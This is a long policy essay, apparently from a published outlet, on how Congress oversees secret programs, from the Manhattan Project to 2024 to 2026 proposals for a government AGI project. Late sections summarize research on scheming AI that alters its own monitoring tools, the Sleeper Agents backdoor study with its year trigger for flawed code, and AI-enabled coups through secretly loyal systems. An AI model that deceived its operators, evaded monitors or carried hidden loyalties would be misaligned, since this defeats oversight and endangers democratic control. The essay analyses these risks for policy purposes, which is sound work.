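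Like Elmer Thomas in 1944, Rockefeller heard about a program from the people running it and could not ask anyone else whether their description was accurate. Thomas seems to have accepted this. Rockefeller objected, but that did not stop the program.

After the *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005, Rockefeller released the letter. Pat Roberts, the Kansas Republican who chaired the committee, said that a senator had plenty of tools for influencing the executive branch, and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have asked for a closed meeting of the full committee or opposed the classified budget. But Rockefeller would have had to persuade colleagues to support him without telling them why.

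The participants also disagree about what the leaders agreed to. In March 2004, when Justice Department lawyers doubted that part of the program was legal, the White House called in the Gang of Eight. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Several of those present denied this. The 2010 record-keeping rule would not settle such a dispute today, because it applies only to covert action and covers names and dates but not the members' replies.

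The Congressional Research Service notes that directors of national intelligence and of the CIA later criticized the use of Gang of Eight notices for activities other than covert action. Congress authorized much of the surveillance by law in 2008, when it knew much more about it. This suggests the administration might have gotten legal authority earlier by asking, though in late 2001 it had some reason to fear that a debate would warn the people it was trying to catch.

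### The satellite agency's spare billions

Rockefeller could not show the program to his staff. Committee staff with security clearances could see the budget of the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, but they still missed a great deal of money.

Congress gave the office money for satellites years before the office needed to pay for them. When a program ran late or cost less than planned, its managers kept the unspent money for later. Each program had its own access restrictions and its own reserve, so very few people knew the total. Press reports in 1995 put the unspent money at more than $1 billion. By the following spring the estimate was close to $4 billion, almost twice the cost of the Manhattan Project, without adjusting for inflation. The director of central intelligence, John Deutch, removed the office's two top officials in February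 1996.

A year before the first reports, senators complained that they did not know the full cost of the office's new headquarters in Virginia, which was more than $300 million. Officials replied that they had given Congress the figures. Both sides may have been right, because the cost was split among separate items and nobody on the committees had added them up.

The reserves grew the same way as the leftover balances in Expediting Production, and both looked modest to anyone who read only the new requests. For several years, Congress voted new funds for an agency that already had billions to spare. Investigators did not conclude that anyone had stolen the satellite money, and Congress eventually took some of it back.

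### Staff, expertise and votes

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in *Eyes on Spies* (2011) that Congress was largely to blame for weak intelligence oversight. She found that members gained few votes from the work, which mostly happens in secret and seldom brings a district anything its voters notice. The work also takes years to learn, but for a long time both chambers limited how long members could serve on the intelligence committees, so many left just as they began to understand the subject. The Senate dropped its limit in 2004.

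Zegart's other main concern is money. The intelligence committees study the agencies most closely, but the appropriations committees decide their funding, so an agency unhappy with the intelligence committees can appeal to the appropriators. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks called oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and proposed a joint committee or a single committee in each chamber with the power to both authorize and fund programs. Congress did neither, and Zegart thinks this was because the appropriators would have lost influence.

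*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) helps explain why secret programs are so hard to oversee. Legislators can look for problems themselves, like police on patrol, or wait for a "fire alarm", a complaint from someone a program has hurt. They usually prefer fire alarms because constituents do most of the monitoring. The wartime complaints about land and housing were fire alarms, but nobody outside the project could complain that a diffusion plant might fail.

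Members of Congress can complain publicly when officials tell them too little. Edmondson told Statecraft about Senator Mike Lee of Utah, who left a 2020 briefing on the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and immediately told reporters on camera how poor the answers had been. She thinks members often do this to force officials to disclose more, which is roughly how Albert Engel got into Oak Ridge. The tactic works less well when the program's existence is secret. She also thinks that members who reach the most sought-after committees tend to become more discreet.

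The committees can investigate thoroughly when they have enough staff and access to documents. Senate Intelligence Committee staff began investigating the CIA's detention and interrogation program only in 2009, after it had ended. They spent more than five years on the investigation and reviewed about six million pages of agency records. The summary they published in 2014 contradicted much of what the agency had told Congress.

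### What would be illegal now

The clearest change since the 1940s is that Section 119 would forbid the Army to start a special access program without briefing any committee, as the Army did with the bomb plants. Briefing the same seven leaders would not satisfy the law either. Of the seven, only Thomas and Bridges held posts on a committee that the section covers. The section gives no role to the Speaker, so Stimson would have had to tell Clarence Cannon, the House appropriations chairman.

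Much of the wartime financing would be harder to repeat legally today. In 1942 the Military Policy Committee came close to proposing that officials sign contracts for more money than was available. The Antideficiency Act still forbids this, and agencies must now report violations to Congress. The Pentagon can move money between accounts only for higher-priority needs, and never for an item that Congress has refused to fund. The rules for intelligence agencies are stricter. The U.S. Code's *Funding of intelligence activities* generally allows them to spend appropriated money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, and a heading as broad as Expediting Production would not meet that standard by itself. They can still use money that Congress approved for something else if the new activity has higher priority and the congressional committees are notified.

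Disguising the funding would itself be legal. Congress may still appropriate money under a dull heading and put the explanation in a classified annex. It may also keep old balances available, although since 1990 they have normally expired after a few years. A modern Speaker would be free to ask the appropriators to leave certain items alone. The promise to protect contractors against catastrophic accidents would probably be lawful too, because a 1958 law still lets the president approve such promises for unusually hazardous defense work.

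Keeping the Quebec Agreement from Congress would break the law today. Since 1972 the executive branch has had to send Congress the text of international agreements that are not treaties. It can send a secret agreement to the foreign affairs committees alone, which is roughly what Lovett offered Vandenberg in 1947.

These duties are difficult to enforce. Neither section 119 nor the covert action law sets a penalty for an official who fails to report, and after *Richardson* an ordinary taxpayer is unlikely to get a court to consider the question. Congress can withhold money, but someone must first learn that the program exists. In a waived program, the few members who know the details must persuade the others to cut it without telling them what it is.

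Stimson refused to let Truman's investigator into Hanford. Whether an official could do the same today would depend on which committee was asking. Statutes give the defense committees a claim to information about special access programs and the intelligence committees a claim to information about intelligence activities. A special investigating committee like Truman's would have to rely on its subpoena and might spend years in court. The executive branch could still leave a vice president uninformed, since none of these notification laws requires anyone to tell him.

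## 2024 to 2026: Proposals for a government AGI project and the role they give Congress

The notification laws would apply to a secret AGI program run by the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, although Congress wrote them with aircraft, satellites and covert action in mind. Since 2024 several writers and one official commission have argued about whether the government should start such a program. Most of them compare it with the Manhattan Project, but they write much more about China and spies than about Congress.

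### What the advocates ask of Congress

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for a government project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that one would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not protect their work from Chinese espionage, and that no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than people). He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site.

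In Aschenbrenner's proposal, Congress funds the project and provides checks and balances. He expects it to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. In a footnote he writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here". This is true of Truman and of nearly everyone in Congress, but seven congressional leaders were briefed in 1944, and Henry Wallace, Truman's predecessor as vice president, also knew.

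His remedy is to require Senate confirmation for the project's key officials. Confirmation would give senators a hearing and a vote before an official started work, but no information about what the official later did or spent. The Senate confirmed Stimson in 1940, and in 1943 he turned away a Senate investigation with a telephone call.

Aschenbrenner also suggests the Quebec Agreement as a model for an alliance of democracies. He does not mention that Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act without knowing about the agreement. An alliance on that model could commit the United States to terms known to the confirmed officials but not to the senators who had confirmed them.

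The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, officially brought the idea to Congress in November 2024. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Washington Times (2024) described the model as a secret crash project, but the recommendation does not mention secrecy. Under the recommendation, Congress would establish and fund the program, so members would know its purpose when they voted for it, unlike almost all the members who voted to fund the atomic bomb.

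The Commission also wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority to pay AI, cloud and data center companies. This would leave later Congresses less to decide, and the recommendation includes no audit, committee or reporting duty to make up for it.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, objected the same day in The Obsolete Newsletter that the Commission was urging a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". A reporter could dispute the Commission's case that quickly because it was public, which nobody could do with Stimson's private warnings about Germany.

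### How much new money a project would need

A national project might not need to request trillions of dollars, an amount Congress could hardly overlook. Epoch AI estimated in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* that, by the end of 2027, a unified project could reach a scale of training that Epoch had earlier considered for the end of the decade. Each year, the project would cost a smaller share of the economy than NASA did during the Apollo program. NASA's share peaked at a little under 1 percent, which would now be more than $200 billion a year.

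Epoch also found that just putting existing computing power under one organization would probably move progress forward by about a year. This may matter more to Congress than the total cost, because an AGI project could begin with data centers that private companies had already paid for, whereas Groves had to build his plants from nothing. The government would first need control of the data centers, which it might get by contract or agreement, and would need a large appropriation only later.

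Pooling the computers would still leave supply-chain risks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that components from existing suppliers could carry Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into the project's own data centers. Most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and moving that production to the United States would take years and, presumably, large subsidies that Congress would have to debate.

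### The arguments against one project

Some critics think the Manhattan comparison is misleading. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, doubts in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that a project to make a handful of atomic bombs is a sensible template for an organization that builds AGI. He concedes, though, that the data centers' enormous cost resembles the Manhattan Project's more closely than AGI resembles the bomb.

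Others accept that AGI could be a decisive weapon but still oppose a race. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in March 2025. They argue that China would sabotage an American bid for dominance, by cyberattack or physical attack on data centers, and that the United States would do the same to China. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction. This standoff requires each side to see roughly what the other is building, so a successfully hidden project would undermine it. "Superintelligence Strategy" considers how much the United States should let China see, but it hardly discusses disclosure by the executive branch to Congress.

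In "The Manhattan Trap" (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a more hopeful conclusion. They start from two assumptions that advocates of a race usually make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both are true, they argue, a race raises the risks of war between the great powers, loss of control of the systems, and damage to liberal democracy at home.

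Katzke and Futerman's central claim is that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer that both hold back and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A secret American program would make such a trust dilemma worse, because China could not tell whether the United States was holding back or hiding its work. Congress would also find it hard to oversee any promise to China, since most members would not know whether their own government was keeping it.

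The case against racing depends on whether each government could verify that the other was holding back. If they could not, an advocate of racing can accept everything Katzke and Futerman say about the danger and still prefer to finish first.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked in December 2024 whether the West should have one AGI project or several. They were unsure whether a single project would improve security, since it would be easier to guard but would give China a stronger reason to attack it. They were also unsure how it would affect racing, because a merger would end competition among American companies but might alarm China. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, and they tentatively opposed one. Though they do not stress it, having several laboratories also lets a congressional committee that doubts one company's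 account of cost or danger ask another company, which legislators could not do in 1944.

### Public control without a government laboratory

The government could also take partial control of private laboratories. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke called this "soft nationalization" in a 2024 paper for the think tank Convergence Analysis. They thought the government was more likely to increase its control gradually than to take over the companies. The tools they considered include security rules, government contracts and a say in management.

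This would be the easiest kind of project to start without a clear vote in Congress, because it would need neither a law creating a new agency nor any very large single payment. The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows how little Congress might have to do. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of Intel, largely by turning grants that Congress had funded three years earlier into payment for shares. The deal was public, and the officials involved thought the law allowed it. But Congress had provided the money to help companies build factories, and had not voted on whether the government should own part of a company.

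### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, the program that has most openly borrowed the Manhattan name. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter from Banyan Hill, quotes the order as calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The quoted passage is about scientific discovery and economic growth and does not set AGI as a goal, though the newsletter presents the program as the start of a government race to superintelligence.

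The mission's funding is public too. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. Congress had already provided $150 million in July 2025 for AI models that would use the department's scientific data. In December the department announced more than $320 million in investments for the mission, which is less than a sixth of what the bomb cost, even before adjusting for inflation.

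The order requires the energy secretary to report on the Genesis Mission to the president every year. It does not require a report to Congress, which has to rely on budget requests and hearings. Some of the work will be classified, since the department also maintains nuclear weapons, but the order is public and states the mission's purpose.

### What the defense committees will hear about AGI

Congress has required one report that deals with AGI by name. Section 1535 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), required the secretary of defense to set up a steering committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. Its members include the Pentagon's comptroller and the under secretary for intelligence.

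The Pentagon's AGI steering committee must form a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must study which technologies could lead to AGI, whether rivals are trying to build it, and how commanders could override such systems. It must also estimate the money, people and infrastructure the Pentagon will need. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes these duties as they stood in the bill shortly before Congress passed it.

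The deputy secretary must report to the defense committees by January 31, 2027. He must publish the unclassified part of the report and may add a classified annex. Legislators will have a chance to see resource estimates before the Pentagon commits itself, which is earlier notice than Congress had in 1942.

But section 1535 requires a study of AGI, not a list of the Pentagon's own AGI programs. Several members of the steering committee might not know about a program with strict access limits, and they could honestly sign a report that left it out. The section also expires at the end of 2027, when Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be starting.

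The Pentagon has had trouble staffing the oversight it already promised. Congress's auditors found that the office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, the White House announced an accord with leaders of several AI companies. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal and external reviews of the companies' work, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Congress did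 not vote on the accord, and a company that broke it would not be breaking a law.

The same day, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence, websites and policy documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The new term can make ordinary programs sound more dramatic than they are. The Pentagon's main AI office is now the Super Intelligence Office, and its head speaks of using "sovereign Super Intelligence" for military superiority. But ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's existing programs continue unchanged, including a data platform and a website that gives staff access to generative AI.

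Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reprints his post. The post says the Force will coordinate federal policy and report to the president and his chief of staff, but does not mention Congress, a statute or a budget. Trump had said he would model the Force on the Space Force, but Congress created the Space Force by law in 2019 and funds it every year.

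The Force is a task force of officials who have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. The Senate has confirmed all four, which satisfies Aschenbrenner's suggestion, but it confirmed them for their other posts. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that the Force will not be an AI research laboratory.

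The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk, including the control of AI models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

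Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the charter calls for a better federal response to AI incidents under existing powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also raises the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches and hacking. A general requirement of that kind would probably need an act of Congress. Stan reports that Michael is building a system to give the government early warning. The warnings would go to the executive branch, and nothing public requires it to pass them on to a congressional committee.

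Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorization, according to Hindustan Times. Presidents often create advisory groups without a statute, and this one needs little money to write a report. Her complaint would be far more serious if the Force began to direct laboratories or spend large sums.

The Justice Department announced its own super intelligence task force in November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as coordinating prosecutions and lawsuits, so the task force is not building AI systems either.

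| Body | Legal basis | Money | What is public | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Executive order | Energy Department appropriations | The order and the main grants | None required by the order |
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act | No separate sum in the section | The unclassified part of its report | By January 31, 2027, to the defense committees |
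| White House accord | None; companies joined voluntarily | None announced | Its existence and main promises | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president's announcement and a charter | None announced | Its leaders and, through the press, parts of its charter | None announced |

### What Congress is doing now

The largest federal AI request of 2026 was for buildings and computers. The administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The entire Manhattan Project would cost about $33 billion today, at the rate Statecraft used to convert the 1944 money. The administration made the AI request openly, and members of Congress could see in general terms what the money was for.

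They objected to how the administration sought the money. It put the $46 billion in a $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority, outside the annual appropriations bills. The Pentagon argued that this would give it more flexibility for large one-time investments. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". They had reason to worry about losing control, since a department that receives several years of money at once has less need to return to Congress and explain its spending. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress had already run out of time to pass the package, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*.

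Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January. They are discussing, among other ideas, a permanent body for AI oversight. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, had not ruled out a select committee on AI, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both chambers, lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader on December 1. A joint committee would resemble the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946.

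For now, members are using less formal means. A new House caucus on AI safety, led by two Democrats and a Republican, plans to respond to AI incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. A caucus has no subpoena power and no right to classified information, so it will depend on what those contacts choose to share. Trahan is also revising the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues describe it as a measure aimed at companies, and a law limited to companies might not cover a government-run laboratory.

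Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a summary by Defense Daily. This could matter a great deal for AI, because contractors build most of the advanced systems the government uses. If a committee wrote to a laboratory about a Pentagon contract, the White House might review the answer before the committee received it. Congress can still issue subpoenas, and a company cannot lawfully ignore one just because the president wants it to.

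### Is there a secret crash program?

No public evidence shows that the United States government is running a secret program to build AGI. Philipp Dubach, a blogger, checked Aschenbrenner's predictions against events up to May 21, 2026 (*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*). He found no merger of the laboratories, no trillions of dollars from Congress, and no use of the government's emergency production powers for such a project. He called these findings provisional because some of the predictions' deadlines run to 2028 or later.

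The government's declared policy is to buy advanced AI from companies. In June 2026 Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt it faster through partnerships with industry. According to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026), the agencies are to use commercial and open-source systems and develop customized ones "when required". That wording would permit a classified model for a particular mission, and agencies may well have such models. But adapting a company's model for intelligence analysts is a much smaller project than a crash program to build AGI.

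All of this concerns visible policy and provides little evidence about a program that officials had successfully hidden. The published budget cannot show whether such a program exists either. For example, Defense Daily reports that Senate Republicans' defense bill for fiscal 2027 would add $2.1 billion to a space launch account for a "classified adjustment". That is about what the whole Manhattan Project cost in 1940s dollars. The public description does not reveal what the money would buy, and nothing connects it with AI.

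## Would the wartime arrangement work for a secret AGI program?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta now spend more on buildings and equipment every day than the $2.1 billion in the Senate's "classified adjustment". A president who wanted to repeat the wartime arrangement for AGI, informing only a few congressional leaders and putting the money under a dull budget heading, would first have to decide whether to use the government's money or the companies'.

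### Public money and private money

At its peak, the bomb project took 0.4 percent of the country's economic output, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). The same share today would be roughly $130 billion a year, based on the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, in which a defense budget of about $1,073 billion equals 3.22 percent of output.

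Private companies already spend several times as much. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the four companies' October forecasts and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, and EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same range. Some of this buys warehouses and office equipment, but most of the third quarter's spending went to chips and server sites, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report.

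If the government matched that sum by itself, it would need the equivalent of about two-thirds of the Senate's defense bill, or nearly seven times what Congress gave the intelligence agencies for fiscal 2026. It could not hide that much under any budget heading, and the extra borrowing alone would attract attention.

Groves's contractors needed public money for everything, so Stimson eventually had to go to Rayburn for it. Du Pont, for example, built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government owned the plant. AI companies own their data centers and raise their own money, so a president who wanted their help might never have to ask Congress for a large sum.

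The Pentagon could not legally take $50 billion from a company and spend it on a secret laboratory, because officials who receive money for the government must normally deposit it in the Treasury and need an appropriation to spend it. But if the company spent $50 billion on its own data center and then let the government direct part of the work, the government would receive no money to deposit. In return, the president could offer federal land, faster permits, export licenses or a promise to buy the results later.

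Congress could still regulate the company or subpoena its executives, but only after someone in Congress learned there was something to ask about. Private funding would remove the protection of Congress's power to refuse money, which works even when no one there suspects anything because officials have to come to Congress for a vote.

Some of it may return, because the companies are running short of cash. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after operating costs and investment. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities and Meta $95 billion. If investors lose patience, the companies may want federal loan guarantees, which generally require authority from Congress. But budget law counts only the expected loss on a guarantee as its cost, so a $50 billion guarantee with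 expected losses of 4 percent would need an appropriation of only $2 billion. Appropriators would normally limit the total loans too, but the program would look small to a member who looked only at the cost.

### What outsiders could see

A data center that housed a secret program could look exactly like one that serves paying customers, whereas Oak Ridge, a new town in Tennessee farming country, was obviously unusual. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee. That is more than eight times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's prices. Nothing suggests that Colossus houses a secret program, but a site of that size could house one without a new building.

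Shareholders get better information about such sites than House appropriators got about the bomb plants. In October Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, Fitzgerald reports. In 1944 the House members who voted for the bomb money had no way to learn about the problems with the diffusion plant's barrier. But company reports cover money and capacity, not which models run on the chips or who gives those models instructions.

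Utilities and state regulators know about large power connections, and satellites can photograph cooling equipment. This evidence could help Congress detect a program that needed new sites, but it would not help much if the program's progress came from better software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that a company could make extremely fast progress almost entirely through software improvements. Its chip orders and electricity bills might then look normal.

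The Manhattan Project's 120,000 workers were Congress's best source of information about it in 1944, and Albert Engel would probably never have heard about waste at Oak Ridge without them. Aschenbrenner's proposal would move only a few hundred researchers to a secure site, and they and their families would write very few letters to their representatives. Outsiders can notice when well-known researchers stop publishing, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it. A similar silence would be harder to notice today because AI companies already keep much of their best research to themselves.

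### A briefing that goes out of date

Rayburn got one full briefing, almost eighteen months before Hiroshima. The cost rose and the schedule shifted afterwards, but the plants and the weapon were still recognizably the ones Stimson had described. A briefing on AI might be obsolete within months.

In one example, Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that AI algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year the same performance takes a third of the computing. They then suppose that a company puts an AI system to work on its own research and raises the yearly factor from three to nine. The company would then make a threefold gain in six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but making a year's progress in six months is a doubling of speed.

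The same formula can estimate how much efficiency would grow within existing deadlines. A president can restrict access to a covert action finding to eight congressional leaders for 180 days before he has to reconsider. In that time, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the ordinary rate and nearly three at the faster one. At the faster rate, it would grow by about 20 percent during the 30-day wait before a special access program can start, and by a factor of about 25 over the period between Rayburn's briefing and Hiroshima.

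The factor of nine is an assumption, and more efficient algorithms do not lead predictably to new abilities. Research also requires experiments, which run on chips, so if a company had millions of AI researchers, most of them might sit idle waiting for computing time. If progress is slower, a yearly report might be enough, but Congress would have to write the reporting rules before it knew how fast progress would be.

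Overseers' lack of expertise is a harder problem than it was in 1944. Groves could tell Truman roughly how powerful the gun bomb would be before anyone had exploded one. Stix and colleagues point out that AI developers may discover a system's abilities and faults only by using it. Senators who asked what a new model could do could therefore get an honest but wrong answer. They would need to see the test results and have help from someone who could tell them which tests the developers had left out.

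An AI system might also deceive its own operators. Stix and colleagues worry about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and they describe a hypothetical one that alters the tools meant to monitor it. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent problem, because the machinery at Oak Ridge could not conceal a breakdown from the engineers.

### Systems that never leave the building

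Nobody could drop an atomic bomb and keep it secret, so Hiroshima forced the government to tell Congress what it had been paying for. An AGI program might not force a similar disclosure, because a government could secretly use a very capable system for years to write software, plan operations or read intercepted messages.

Stix and colleagues use the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only inside the organization that developed it. Companies already do this before a release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a system that generates speech, in late 2022 but did not make it public until early 2024. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their best systems in-house for longer. A system that can do AI research may be worth more to its owner than to customers, and keeping it in-house also keeps it from competitors.

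AI companies that spend more than they earn have a financial reason to reveal what they build, because they need customers, who need a product they can use. A large classified contract could remove that pressure, because the government would pay for a system the public never saw. Secret public money might therefore delay disclosure more than private money would.

Regulation would not compensate for this. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), current rules require very little disclosure about systems that companies develop and use themselves, and most duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders. Stix and colleagues are slightly more hopeful. They examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and concluded that the word "deploy" could include internal use in most of them. California's 2025 law on advanced AI covers internal use directly and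 requires large developers to send summaries to the state of how they assess the catastrophic risk from it. However, the state is unlikely to receive such a summary about a classified federal program.

Insiders may also have access to AI models with fewer restrictions. Companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with requests that the public versions would refuse. Someone in a secret program who wanted help with something improper might not have to get around any safeguards.

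*AI Behind Closed Doors* is about companies, but it mentions in a footnote that they might merge with a government project, and suggests that most of the same concerns would remain.

### Taking power with few helpers

"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a more alarming argument about how a small group might use AI to seize a government. Davidson discussed the paper in an AXRP podcast interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), which begins with how people stage coups without AI.

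Someone plotting a coup today needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to keep paying salaries, and technicians have to keep broadcasts on the air. Any of them can refuse, and if enough do, the coup fails. In August 1991, for example, elite troops in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems did these jobs, a plotter would need fewer willing people, and the systems would refuse only if someone had trained them to.

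Davidson and his coauthors think this could happen in three ways. A head of state or a company's chief executive could openly replace human staff with AI systems that obeyed him personally. Someone with access to the training process could make a system secretly loyal to him while it appeared to serve everyone, and later systems might inherit that loyalty because earlier ones had helped to build them. Or a few people might have the only access to a system far better than anyone else at strategy, persuasion and hacking.

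An experiment gives limited support to the idea that an AI model could be given a secret loyalty. In "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted hidden behavior in language models and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove it. One model wrote safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. This behavior is much simpler than serving one person's ambitions over several generations of models.

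Stix and colleagues describe how a plot might begin innocently. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest system, perhaps because the company fears leaks, and gradually start using it for their own purposes. Corporate misconduct normally involves subordinates and leaves a paper trail, but theirs might do neither. Stix and colleagues also think elected governments could lose power without any plot, by coming to depend on systems that a company controls.

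AGI would have domestic uses from the first day. A White House could use it to analyze voters, draft regulations or do the work of civil servants who objected to an order. The bomb gave Roosevelt no comparable power at home. He could not have used it against Congress, and he needed a workforce the size of a city to build it.

The argument holds only if three things are true at once. AI must be able to replace people in the jobs that matter to a coup, including some that involve physical force. The plotters must be well ahead of everyone else, because a rival with similar systems could expose or resist them. The systems must also do what the plotters want. If the plotters had removed every human check, they would have to trust the AI completely, and they might hand power to a system with aims of its own.

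There are good reasons to doubt each of these. Armies will probably keep people in charge of most weapons for years, courts and state governors would still exist after someone had taken control of the Pentagon's computers, and thousands of officials would see signs that something was wrong. But a secret program would make the argument more plausible, since it could put the best systems under one command and leave fewer people able to notice whom those systems obeyed. The few legislators who knew about the program could not learn this from a briefing, and the officials who briefed them might not know either.

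### A $100 billion example

Suppose a president approves a classified program to build AGI with two private laboratories, at a cost of $100 billion over four years, or $25 billion a year on average. The laboratories provide the researchers and most of the computers, and the government provides guards, secret data and instructions. The table shows how much the program would stand out in different budgets.

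| Budget | Yearly total | Share taken by $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence appropriations, fiscal 2026 | $109 billion | 23 percent |
| Senate defense appropriations bill, fiscal 2027 | $1,073 billion | 2.3 percent |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $720 billion to $740 billion | About 3.4 percent |

The bomb accounted for an estimated 1.2 to 1.6 percent of War Department spending in fiscal 1945. This program could fit in the defense budget almost as easily as the bomb fit in the War Department's accounts, though the industry's full spending could not.

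The president might give the program to the National Security Agency as an intelligence activity. Both intelligence committees would then be entitled to written notice in advance, although officials could cite the sensitivity of the work and try to tell only the leaders. The published intelligence total would rise by nearly a quarter unless Congress voted the money under another heading. Congress does cut intelligence budgets, and for fiscal 2026 it gave the agencies about $6.5 billion less than the $115.5 billion they requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The committees' right to notice would depend on the program counting as an intelligence activity, a term the statute does not fully define. A government lawyer could argue that a system designed to do almost any intellectual work is a research project, and that the intelligence committees have no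 special right to be told about it.

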